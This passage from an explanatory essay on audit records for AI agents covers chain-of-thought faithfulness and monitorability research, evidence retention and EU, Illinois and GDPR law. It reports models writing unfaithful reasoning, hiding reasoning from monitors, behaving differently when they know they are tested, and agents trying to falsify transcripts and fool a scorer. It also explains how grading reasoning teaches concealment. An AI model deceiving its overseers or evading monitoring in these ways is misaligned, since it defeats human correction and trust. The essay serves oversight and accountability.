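4. The harness's working memory
5. Logs of requests and responses
6. The searchable store of policy pages, which changes whenever someone edits a page
7. Saved records of the agent's tool calls, and any notes it keeps between conversations
8. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training
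9. The training data, and records of how the developer used it

Three weeks after the refund, the first four are gone unless someone set up recording beforehand. Whether the next three still exist depends on the supplier's practices. The weights and training data probably still exist, but the AI developer has them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe this as an inversion, in which the party that first suffers from an incident often cannot get the evidence that could best explain it.

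They divide investigations by how much access the investigator has. A white-box investigator has the model's weights and training data, a grey-box investigator has the logs and other records of the deployed system, and a black-box investigator can observe only inputs and outputs. In the sofa case, these would roughly be the AI developer, the supplier and the retailer.

| Access | Investigator | What they could do | Confidence in the cause |
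|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | AI developer | Examine the model's internals and trace behaviour to training data | High |
| Grey-box | Supplier | Read the context and tool calls, and replay the run with changes | Medium |
| Black-box | Retailer | Send test messages to the agent and compare its answers | Low |

Their example is a hypothetical financial firm whose agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The AI developer traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples. The firm reruns the agent and finds that a suspicious document in its search system doesn't reproduce the behaviour on its own, which weakens that explanation without identifying another. The regulator can show that the agent behaves badly, but not whether the fault lies in the model, which the developer has by then updated, or in what the agent was reading.

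The example illustrates the framework but doesn't test it, and nobody has yet evaluated the framework on a collection of real investigations. More access also doesn't always bring more certainty. In the sofa case, the supplier could settle the matter quickly by finding the wrong policy page, while the AI developer might learn nothing from the model's weights. Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves warn that white-box methods are often approximate for large models and give indications rather than proof.

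White-box access matters most when the context contains nothing suspicious. The model's internal calculations are the first thing lost, but the developer can recreate them, apart from small rounding differences, by running the same weights over the same text. The developer could then look for signs that the model had represented the refund as late internally before paying it. This works only if the text includes the reasoning the model wrote before paying the refund. If that reasoning was not kept, the developer would have to generate new reasoning and would be examining a different run.

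## Does recorded reasoning show why the agent acted?

Suppose the supplier did keep the refund agent's reasoning, and the accountant finds these lines just before the payment:

```
Delivered 31 July, 45 days ago. Policy allows refunds within 60 days.
The request is in time. Refund $1,800.
```

This looks like the answer: the agent applied the limit from last year's policy page. But the accountant could draw three separate conclusions from the lines, and each needs different evidence:

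- The model wrote the trace before the payment.
- The trace contains information that helps to predict the payment.
- The trace states what caused the payment.

An audit trail can prove only that the trace came before the payment. If the gateway logs a hash of the trace before it allows the payment, and a witness outside the company holds a hash of the log, nobody can add the trace later. A harness can still log a sentence that the model never wrote (Dai et al.), so a matching copy from the model's provider makes the proof stronger. Proving that the trace came first rules out an explanation that the agent made up afterwards, like the Replit agent's claim that it had "panicked". But people often write justifications for decisions they have already made, and a model may do the same.

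*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) gives a formal condition for when a trace helps predict an output. Let X be the prompt, Z the trace and O the output. The quantity I(Z; O | X) measures how much the trace reveals about the output to someone who already knows the prompt. If it is zero, reading the trace does not help predict the output. The condition that it be above zero is easy to meet. A trace containing only "Refund $1,800", for example, predicts the payment perfectly but gives no reason for it.

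Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how well a reader can predict or detect a behaviour, and "faithfulness" to mean how far a trace reflects what determined the output. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that evidence for either property doesn't establish the other.

### The hint experiment

Researchers can't look up a model's reasons, so they plant one and check whether it appears in the recorded reasoning. For example, a model might answer C to a multiple-choice question, then switch to A when researchers add a hint such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)". If the answer follows the hint over many trials, the hint is causing the change, and a faithful trace should include the professor's answer as a reason. Turpin and colleagues used such cues in 2023 to show that models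 could write plausible reasons for answers that came from the cue, according to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024).

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, published by Anthropic in 2025, is the best-known version of this test. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 several kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, and a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and R1 about 39%.

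Other teams got very different rates from the same model. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans found that R1 described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A single model's rate can therefore be very low or very high depending on the hint, and none of these figures is the probability that a refund agent's trace is faithful.

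A missing hint also doesn't prove that the trace is false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that the test assumes a network's computation can be neatly described as a series of steps. METR repeated Anthropic's tests in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) and found two more problems. A model can guess the right letter in a multiple-choice question, so a correct answer doesn't prove that it used the hint. The three hints METR copied were also so simple that every model it tested could understand them without writing anything down.

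Some researchers make the opposite mistake and treat written reasoning as a way to interpret the model. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that used written reasoning did this. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did.

The hint test also catches only one kind of misleading trace. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, match three kinds with different tests:

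| What goes wrong | Test |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer and then writes reasons for it | Plant a hint and check whether the trace mentions it |
| Writing helps the model, but the words don't describe what it computes | Cut or alter the trace and check whether performance drops as expected |
| The exact choice of words carries a meaning that an ordinary reader can't see | Reword the trace and check whether performance drops |

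No leading AI developer publishes results for the full set. Davies and Bearman note that Anthropic still describes unfaithful reasoning in its recent system cards (the reports developers publish with a new model), although the trend is improving in its more powerful models. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. It looked for inconsistencies on standard tests, such as a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifying it differently each time. Reasoning models did better than others but were still not entirely faithful.

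### When the model has to write things down

A model produces each token in one pass through its network, which limits how much computation it can do per token. To solve a harder problem, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as people do with long division. So a trace should be most informative when the model can't solve the problem without it.

METR tested this with maths problems that were too hard for the models and had whole numbers as answers, which made guessing impractical. It added one of 131 clues to each problem. Some clues were trivial, but in a harder one, two people discuss a brainteaser by email, and one mentions that adding 4 to the brainteaser's solution gives the target answer. A model that got the problem right had presumably used the clue.

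In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning. METR found only three of these runs in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

That result depends on a lenient definition of faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it saw the numbers in a dream and then works out 23. METR counts this as faithful because the model wrote out the steps of the calculation. The models were unreliable even on complex clues under the stricter test of whether they mentioned the clue. The difference matters in the sofa case because the accountant mostly wants to know where "60 days" came from. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, since without it Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them over 85% of the time.

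Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that reasoning traces become monitorable when the task requires them. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues found exceptions in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026). They gave small open-weight models details of thyroid patients and asked for one of ten diagnoses. For each case, they generated large batches of answers with and without one detail, such as the patient's sex. They then used the two success rates to calculate the minimum share of correct answers that depended on that detail, using the same calculation as for the fake approval in the sofa case.

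The researchers then restricted the calculation to cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of reaching the right diagnosis without written reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry about the drug thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never included either detail as a reason, though many listed it at the start with the rest of the patient's information.

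One possible explanation is that the model needs written reasoning for only part of a task. It might write out the conversion of laboratory values, then let the patient's age affect the final answer without mentioning it. Bürger and colleagues tested this by adding the missing detail only once the model had settled on a diagnosis. Sex then had about 7% of its usual effect, and thyroxine about 14%. So most of the influence had passed through the written reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't mention the detail.

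The models had at most 31 billion parameters and did harmless tasks, and a larger model might behave differently. The researchers also stress that their method describes large sets of traces. It can't show whether a detail influenced a particular answer, which is what the accountant wants to know.

There is little reason to trust the trace in the sofa refund case. The model can compare 45 with 60 without writing anything down, so it could have decided to pay first and written the comparison afterward. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were planning over many steps, so METR had better grounds for relying on what they wrote.

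### Measuring what a reader can learn

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* sets aside the question of causes and introduces tests of whether a second model, the monitor, can work out what the first one did. In some tests, the researchers plant a hint and the monitor has to tell whether it affected the answer. In others, the monitor has to identify the steps the model took, such as the theorem it used in a proof, or a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

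OpenAI combines the monitor's two kinds of success in a score called g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines as a simple product:

```
g-mean² = share of real cases caught × share of innocent cases cleared

careful monitor:           0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72
monitor that flags all:    1.00 × 0.00 = 0
```

In 2025 tests, monitors that could read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, and longer traces were usually easier to monitor. During the training of o3 and GPT-5.1, monitorability held up on average but fell on some tasks that needed little reasoning, where the traces got shorter. OpenAI has since released much of the test suite and added results to its older system cards.

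On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Most of the gap with GPT-5.6 Sol arose because Astra's traces were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. Much of the difference disappeared when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length.

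In two sets of tests, one about destructive actions and one about health questions in which the patient offers an opinion, the planted change still shifted Astra's answers, but the reason in the trace seemed unrelated to that change. On the health questions, Astra's final answers were more open about the patient's influence than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. A supplier should therefore keep the agent's note to the customer as well as its reasoning.

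A monitor that saw only Astra's actions did better than it had with GPT-5.6 Sol, while a monitor that saw everything generally did worse. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to hide something, the model controlled its reasoning text and avoided monitors better than earlier models did. OpenAI had welcomed the earlier models' weakness at this in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

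Astra can also do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could. The UK's AI Security Institute suggests the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. If METR is right that traces are most informative on tasks where the model needs to write out its reasoning, there will be fewer of those tasks with each new model.

Changes in model design could speed this up. According to press reports that OpenAI hasn't fully confirmed, Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it produces a token and so can do more computation between words. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further. The effect measured so far is mild. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested two small models with increasing numbers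 of loops. In stress tests, their traces became less informative on logic, science and engineering questions but stayed fairly stable on the other five tasks.

Google DeepMind has also reported that its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, is harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning is still legible. Davies and Bearman point out that each company uses its own tests, so nobody can rank the models on this.

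Even an informative trace helps only if its reviewer can recognize faulty reasoning. Li and colleagues had a panel of three OpenAI models judge other models' security analyses of program code. The panel also saw the code, each model's final answer, and the correct answer. For one of the models under review, the panel agreed with the human verdict 42% of the time, while approving every analysis would have produced 53% agreement. Across all three models under review, the panel rejected only 4 of the 34 analyses that people had judged incorrect.

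METR's detector was far better at spotting the use of a clue, catching 99.3% of cases and correctly clearing 96.2% of traces in which no clue was used. Suppose the refund agent issued 20,000 late refunds in a year and knowingly broke the rule in 20 of them. A detector with METR's rates would catch nearly all 20 but would also wrongly flag about 760 of the others. Its flags would help in choosing which refunds to examine, but they could not support a finding about any of them.

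### Why OpenAI keeps its graders away from the reasoning

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (often another language model) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Suppose a grader reads the refund agent's traces and gives a low score to "this is past 30 days, but paying will close the case". If only that sentence reveals the breach, the agent can raise its score either by refusing the refund or by paying without writing the sentence, and training doesn't distinguish between the two. Rewarding traces for sounding responsible creates the same problem, because a model that misbehaves can earn the reward by leaving out the reasoning that reveals it.

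For this reason, OpenAI tries to score only what the model does and to hide its reasoning from the graders. But in some training runs for recent models, graders saw the reasoning by accident. OpenAI investigated whether this had damaged monitorability. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research, an outside reviewer, mostly agreed with OpenAI's reassuring analysis.

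Hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough to keep it informative. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that Astra's training involved no significant direct grading of reasoning, yet Astra's traces became less informative. The company is still looking for the cause. Chua and Evans found some evidence that training with reward models, which score a response on how good it seems, makes models less faithful. The same network writes the trace and the answer, so what it learns for one could plausibly affect the other.

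### Could an audit have the same effect?

Storing a trace doesn't train the model, so an audit trail does no harm of this kind by itself. But if the supplier fine-tunes the agent on traces that passed an audit, it applies the same pressure as a grader would. Choosing between model versions by how few worrying sentences they produce would apply a weaker form of that pressure. This is an inference from how training works, not a measured effect of audits.

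There is direct evidence that a model may write differently when it knows its reasoning will be read. In one evaluation, OpenAI found that just telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra wrote about being tested, unprompted, in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. An agent might respond to a quarterly audit as Astra did to a live monitor, or could learn the habit by reading about audits online, but both ideas are conjecture.

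The supplier could easily check its own agent by rerunning 50 old refunds with a line in the instructions saying that auditors read the reasoning, and 50 without that line, then comparing the length and content of the traces. It should also keep the people who audit traces separate from those who tune the agent.

### Recording what happens inside the model

If the text is unreliable, a supplier might record the network itself. For every token, each layer of the network passes a long list of numbers to the next, and researchers call these numbers activations. *The Flight Recorder for AI Agents*, a note published by the research group COAI, proposes storing them alongside the agent's inputs, tool calls and settings. The full record would be enormous. Here is the sum for a model with 80 layers, each passing on 8,192 values of 2 bytes:

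```
80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes      = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 MB per token
1.3 MB × 100,000 tokens   = about 131 GB
```

The same 100,000 tokens would take less than half a megabyte as plain text. An aircraft's data recorder stores 25 hours of flight data in about 35 megabytes, which is enough space for the activations for 26 tokens.

To get around this, COAI suggests that the recorder could normally keep only a run number, a hash of the input and the model version, or a short summary of each layer, and switch to full capture when a safety check raises an alarm. That would have missed the sofa refund, because nothing raised an alarm.

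The more practical option is to store only the text and recompute the activations from it, as the AI developer could for the sofa refund. Randomness in word choice doesn't matter, because the record contains the words the model produced. The supplier would need to store less than half a megabyte of text instead of 131 gigabytes, provided the text included the model's reasoning.

Interpreting the recording is the harder problem. COAI hopes that investigators could inspect the pathways that produced a behaviour instead of debating whether the model "wanted" to deceive. Work from 2026 doesn't support this yet. Li and colleagues recorded the activations of an open-weight model as it reread its own analyses of program code. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that look for patterns in the activations, to tell whether an analysis contained a given step, such as tracing where data flows.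 The probes worked well, but so did ordinary classifiers given only the text, so the result shows only that the activations reflected what the model was reading.

The researchers then removed one of these patterns while the model worked. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed a random pattern. This is some evidence that the pattern affects the answer, though the difference is borderline. In a separate experiment with hints from an authority, seven kinds of analysis failed to find a compact mechanism behind the model's change of answer. A mechanism may exist but be spread too widely for these methods to find.

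At present, an investigator with the activations might show that the refund model represented "late" somewhere in its network, but there is no established way to use that to determine the reason for a particular payment. The tokens and the exact model version are still worth saving, because the methods may improve and someone could apply them to an old case.

### How to weigh a trace

A reasoning trace, like the Replit agent's explanation, is the agent's own account of why it acted, and it is useful mostly where someone can check it. The easiest check is against the context. If the trace mentions a 60-day limit, the saved policy page should contain one, and if it doesn't, the model got the number from somewhere else or made it up. A reviewer can next compare the trace with the agent's actions. If the agent writes "the request is in time" and then enters a false delivery date in the refund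 form, it has contradicted itself, and the form is the better evidence. Replay can then test the stated cause directly.

An admission in a trace deserves more weight than a failure to mention a breach. A model that writes "this is past 30 days, but" has at least mentioned both the rule and the breach. In the hint tests and the thyroid study, models regularly failed to mention things that had changed their answers, so an empty or very short trace doesn't show that the agent did nothing wrong. Admissions need checking too, because OpenAI found that some traces from GPT-5.6 Sol looked like misconduct to the monitor only because the model had tried a shortcut and then undone it.

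A trace is also better evidence of why the agent acted when the task was too long or difficult to do without writing out the reasoning, and when the accountant has the original text rather than a summary.

Li and colleagues suggest that anyone who draws a conclusion from a trace should list each step of the argument and label it as supported, unsupported or assumed. For the sofa refund, with invented replay results, the list might look like this:

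| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The model wrote the trace before the payment | The gateway logged its hash first, and the provider's copy matches | Supported |
| The model had read a page with a 60-day limit | The page's hash matches last year's version | Supported |
| That page makes the agent pay late refunds | It pays in 44 of 50 reruns with the old page, and 2 of 50 with the current one | Supported |
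| The comparison in the trace is how the model decided on this refund | The trace itself | Assumed |

The retailer can fix the policy search without knowing whether the last line of the trace gives the real reason for the payment. If the agent had still paid in 40 of 50 reruns with the current page, the retailer would know that the 60-day limit was probably not why it paid, even though the trace would look just as convincing.

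## Who must keep these records, and who may read them?

As of December 2026, the supplier of the refund agent probably has no AI-specific legal duty to keep the agent's log. The European Union's logging rule for AI systems it classes as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027, and it wouldn't normally cover a refund agent. Illinois will require yearly outside audits of the largest AI developers from 2028, but those audits will cover a developer's safety procedures, not the actions of a particular agent. Neither law expressly requires a company to record an agent's reasoning.

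The supplier therefore decides most of this itself. Its contracts, privacy duties and fear of lawsuits often give it reasons to keep less than an investigator would want.

### Logs under the EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification. Annex I lists EU safety laws for products such as medical devices. Neither annex covers handling complaints about sofas. If the retailer also let the agent decide which customers could buy furniture on credit, that part of its work would probably be high-risk.

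According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must include events that help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use.

For most high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't list the fields a log must contain. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a police database. Those logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. An investigator could find out who approved a false match, but not why the system matched the two faces.

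Articles 12, 19 and 26, which cover logging and retention, don't mention reasoning. A regulator could argue that a reasoning trace is relevant to spotting a risk, especially if it is the only evidence that an agent knowingly broke a rule. But the articles are about events, so a company could reasonably reply that it had logged every tool call.

Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to keep the logs those systems generate. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same duty to deployers, the companies that use the systems. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. The duty covers only logs under the company's control. If a provider rents a model whose developer returns its reasoning in encrypted form, the provider controls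 the encrypted block but not the text inside it.

Six months would be long enough for the retailer's accountant, who found the refund after three weeks, but regulators have much longer to act. The AI Office, a part of the European Commission that enforces some of the Act, can impose a fine up to five years after an infringement. A company that kept its logs for only six months could have deleted them four and a half years before that deadline.

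The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, gives the AI Office its powers. The office can order a company to provide access to its AI systems, explain them, and retain any data needed to check compliance. It can also appoint outside experts and auditors. However, a retention order can only preserve data that still exists when the company receives it. The office's direct powers mainly cover systems built by the same company as the underlying model, so they wouldn't reach a supplier that rents its model from another company. National authorities would supervise that supplier if its system were high-risk.

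The same regulation postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This exemption could cause disputes about agents, because suppliers often replace the model inside them. A new model can change an agent's behaviour completely, but a supplier might argue that replacing one component doesn't change the design.

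The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. Those relevant to logs include ISO/IEC 24970, an international project on logging by AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, a European draft that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Standards matter because Article 12 is general. Once the EU has cited a European standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it can presume that it meets the matching part of the Act. Many companies would then log only what the standard listed. If it left out approvals or model versions, those records would probably be missing across the industry.

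### What Illinois will audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had similar laws, but DLA Piper (2026) notes that Illinois is the first state to require third-party audits. The requirement applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The refund agent's supplier is probably far too small to be covered, but the company that developed the agent's model may be.

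From 2028 such a developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain kinds of behaviour, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

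Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an outside auditor checks each year whether the developer has complied. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an audit of the Act's obligations, but the Act limits the audit to the section on the framework and related publications. The audit therefore does not cover the duty to report incidents to the state, which is in a different section.

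The framework must cover how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. A determined auditor could therefore ask for records like those OpenAI had of its agents' message boards. But the framework and audit provisions don't require a developer to create such records.

The auditor is entitled to see all unredacted materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. OpenAI placed similar limits on METR, which could quote only thirty passages from the agents' reasoning. These limits protect trade secrets, but they make the audit hard to check. A reviewer of a SOC 2 engagement can rerun a query if the accountant kept the refund table, but an auditor in Illinois may leave without any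 data that others could use to repeat the work.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. Either office can request access to the report, but again with redactions. The audit provisions give the state no explicit right to demand the unredacted report. However, the Act exempts any unredacted report the state holds from freedom of information requests, so legislators seem to have expected that the state might sometimes have one. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years.

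### Would the Hugging Face attack have counted?

Illinois will also require developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. New York has the same deadline, while California allows 15 days, according to Levi and colleagues.

This definition may be hard to apply, as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows. Three of the definition's four parts require death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the attack caused none of these. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it doesn't count if it occurs during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

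OpenAI's agents looked for ways to falsify their transcripts. They were taking a test, but it measured their ability to exploit software flaws, so the exception for evaluations might not apply. However, the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer that didn't exist, and METR found only small experiments with false output. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the agents subverted OpenAI's monitoring or raised the risk of a catastrophe.

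Most of the evidence that the agents meant to deceive anyone came from their reasoning traces. A log of commands and outputs might have shown only a malfunctioning tool. So the Illinois definition depends partly on a kind of evidence that neither Illinois nor the EU expressly requires companies to keep.

The 72 hours also start when the developer learns the relevant facts. A developer that keeps few logs, or doesn't read them, will learn those facts later and may never have to report. The annual audit should discourage this if auditors ask how the company would notice an incident, but the Act gives them a lot of discretion.

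### Auditors, brokers and certificates

A California bill on the registration of AI auditors became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version defined a "covered audit" as one that a state statute requires an independent third party to conduct. If the final law uses that definition, a voluntary audit of the retailer's refund agent would not be a covered audit. A register could still help customers find an auditor or check that one exists.

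Financial firms' existing duties to keep records still apply when an agent does the work. Under the AI Act, banks and similar institutions that use high-risk systems must keep those systems' logs as part of the documents required by EU financial law. In the United States, a broker-dealer whose agent compiled its daily list of trades would have to preserve the list under SEC Rule 17a-4, but could probably discard the record of the agent's intermediate steps.

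A supplier can also volunteer for assessment. AIUC-1 is a certification for AI agents, and ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Either could help the retailer choose between suppliers. But a certificate, like a SOC 2 report, doesn't entitle the retailer to open the log. The retailer needs a contract that gives it that right and specifies the fields, the retention period and the circumstances in which it can read the full text.

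| Rule | Who must comply | What they must record | How long they keep it | Who may inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers and deployers | Events relevant to risks, modifications and monitoring | At least six months | National authorities, and the AI Office for some systems |
| EU AI Act, remote biometric identification (from December 2027) | Providers and deployers | Also the time of each use, the database, the matching input and the people who checked it | At least six months | National authorities, and the AI Office for some systems |
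| Illinois Act (audits from 2028) | Large frontier developers | An auditor's report on their compliance, but no set log of agents' actions | Report: while the model is deployed, plus five years | The auditor in full, the state and the public with redactions |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 (in force) | US broker-dealers | Required business records, and changes to them if the firm uses the audit-trail option | Usually three or six years | Securities regulators |

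National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can also get AI Act documents through the market surveillance authority. The last column doesn't list the customer for any of these rules. In Europe, someone who wanted to know what an agent had recorded about them would have to use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to a copy of their personal data.

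### Deleting an entry from a log that nobody can edit

The GDPR also gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, which is hard to do in a log designed to resist deletion. The full context of the sofa refund might include the customer's name, address and past complaints, and the reasoning trace might repeat a remark about an illness or a divorce. If the supplier removes that entry from a hash chain, nobody can check it against the chain any more, or tell from the gap whether it was removed for privacy or concealment.

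A partial solution is to encrypt each entry with its own key before adding it to the chain. To erase an entry, the supplier destroys its key. In this sketch, c2 is the encrypted form of entry 2:

```
h2 = H(c2, h1)        the chain covers the encrypted text

delete entry 2:       c2 is gone, so nobody can recompute h2
destroy key 2:        c2 remains and the chain passes,
                      but nobody can read entry 2
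```

*Agent Flight Recorder* already gives each event a separate key, so a supplier could add this kind of deletion fairly easily. The supplier would need to find every entry that mentions the customer, including the summarising agent's notes. It would also have to destroy every copy of the keys to those entries, including those in backups. Destroying the keys would not remove readable copies elsewhere, such as an extract the supplier gave to an auditor. If the log contains a hash of the original text, someone might still work out a short entry, such as a postcode, from the hash.

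Whether destroying an encryption key counts as erasing the data is legally uncertain, because the GDPR doesn't define erasure or mention keys in connection with it. The supplier could argue that data nobody can read no longer identifies anyone. A regulator could answer that the encrypted text still exists, and that a forgotten copy of the key or a future flaw in the encryption would make it readable again. The supplier's argument seems strong if the supplier can show that no copy of the key survives, but that is difficult to prove.

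The supplier won't always have to erase the data, because the GDPR makes exceptions for data that a company needs to comply with a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. For high-risk systems, the AI Act's six-month rule creates such an obligation. *AI logging under the EU AI Act*, a commentary on the German data protection site datenschutz notizen, describes this minimum as a "legal baseline" for deciding how long to keep logs. The minimum is less helpful for setting an upper limit. Under the GDPR, a company must not keep personal data for longer than the data's purpose requires, so a company that wanted to keep every trace for five years would have to justify that.

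The refund agent isn't high-risk, so its supplier can't rely on the AI Act to justify keeping records, even for the first six months. Accounting law probably covers the payment entry. Keeping the reasoning trace is harder to justify, unless the supplier can show that it needs the trace to investigate mistakes or settle disputes.

An employee could also hide the outdated policy page by destroying that entry's key and claiming that the customer had asked for erasure. The log should therefore record each key's destruction, the reason for it and who approved it, and the supplier should keep the erasure request itself elsewhere. Storing the customer's message separately from the policy page would also help, because erasing the customer's data wouldn't then destroy evidence about the retailer's own documents.

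### Thirty days, or nothing

The company that runs the model may have the best independent copy of what an agent read, but model providers commonly delete customers' requests and responses after about 30 days, and some agree not to store them at all. The sofa refund took place on 14 September, so if the accountant found it three weeks later, on 5 October, the supplier would have about nine days to ask the provider for its copy. If the supplier had a zero-retention agreement, which it may have signed to reassure its own customers about privacy, the provider would have no copy to give.

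Lawsuits give companies another reason to keep fewer records. In a US civil case, each side can demand relevant records from the other. Suppose the retailer sued its supplier over a year of wrongly paid refunds. The retailer's lawyers would ask for the reasoning traces, and a line such as "this is past 30 days, but paying will close the case" would be very damaging to the supplier, even though nobody could be sure it gave the real reason for the payment. The supplier's lawyers can foresee this and may advise a short retention period.

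A company that routinely deletes its logs after 30 days is usually within the law if no rule requires it to keep them. Once it expects a lawsuit, it has to stop deleting anything relevant, and a court may penalise it if it doesn't. If nobody complains in the first few weeks after an incident, the company may therefore have deleted the relevant logs without breaking the law.

Missing records can hurt the supplier too. If a supervisor had approved the refund, the approval entry would be the supplier's best defence, and without it the supplier might have to pay for a mistake it didn't make. A supplier that expects most of its agent's decisions to be right should want to keep approvals and tool calls. It has less reason to keep the reasoning, which is more embarrassing and easier to dispute.

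A company could keep different parts of the record for different periods. It might keep approvals, tool calls, version numbers and hashes for several years, and the full context and reasoning for six months, or longer if someone complains. However, some problems surface late and without a complaint. Six months would have covered the delay in the Medicare case, but not a much longer delay.

### Who will use the record, and for what?

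People are reluctant to keep records partly because of how they expect others to use them. Aviation separates finding the cause of an accident from punishing those responsible, since investigations under Annex 13 aim only at prevention. Most arrangements for AI combine the two or serve another purpose.

In Illinois, a developer must send its incident reports to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The Attorney General is also the only official who can sue under the Act, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Failing to report is itself a violation, but the initial report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. Because the report goes to the official who can sue, the developer has good reason to keep it short.

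Each year from 2029, the state agency must send the legislature and the governor a report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents reviewed. This could be closer to the practice in aviation, where NASA removes names before sharing pilots' accounts of their mistakes. The report's value will depend on how much detail developers provide.

The AI Office may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act. This restriction resembles the limits on cockpit voice recordings, but the Act's purposes include fining the company that supplied the information. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to submit to an investigation. These powers suit a regulator that suspects a breach, but are less suited to persuading an engineer to explain why a warning seemed unimportant at the time.

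SOC 2 reports and certificates help a supplier reassure many customers at once, and a general opinion is enough for that. A retailer with a dispute over one refund needs the log, and a developer trying to prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face needs to know what its staff and its agents were thinking. METR's six days at OpenAI came closest to an aviation inquiry, because METR set out to understand the agents' behaviour and had no power to punish anyone. But METR was there by agreement with OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from METR's report.

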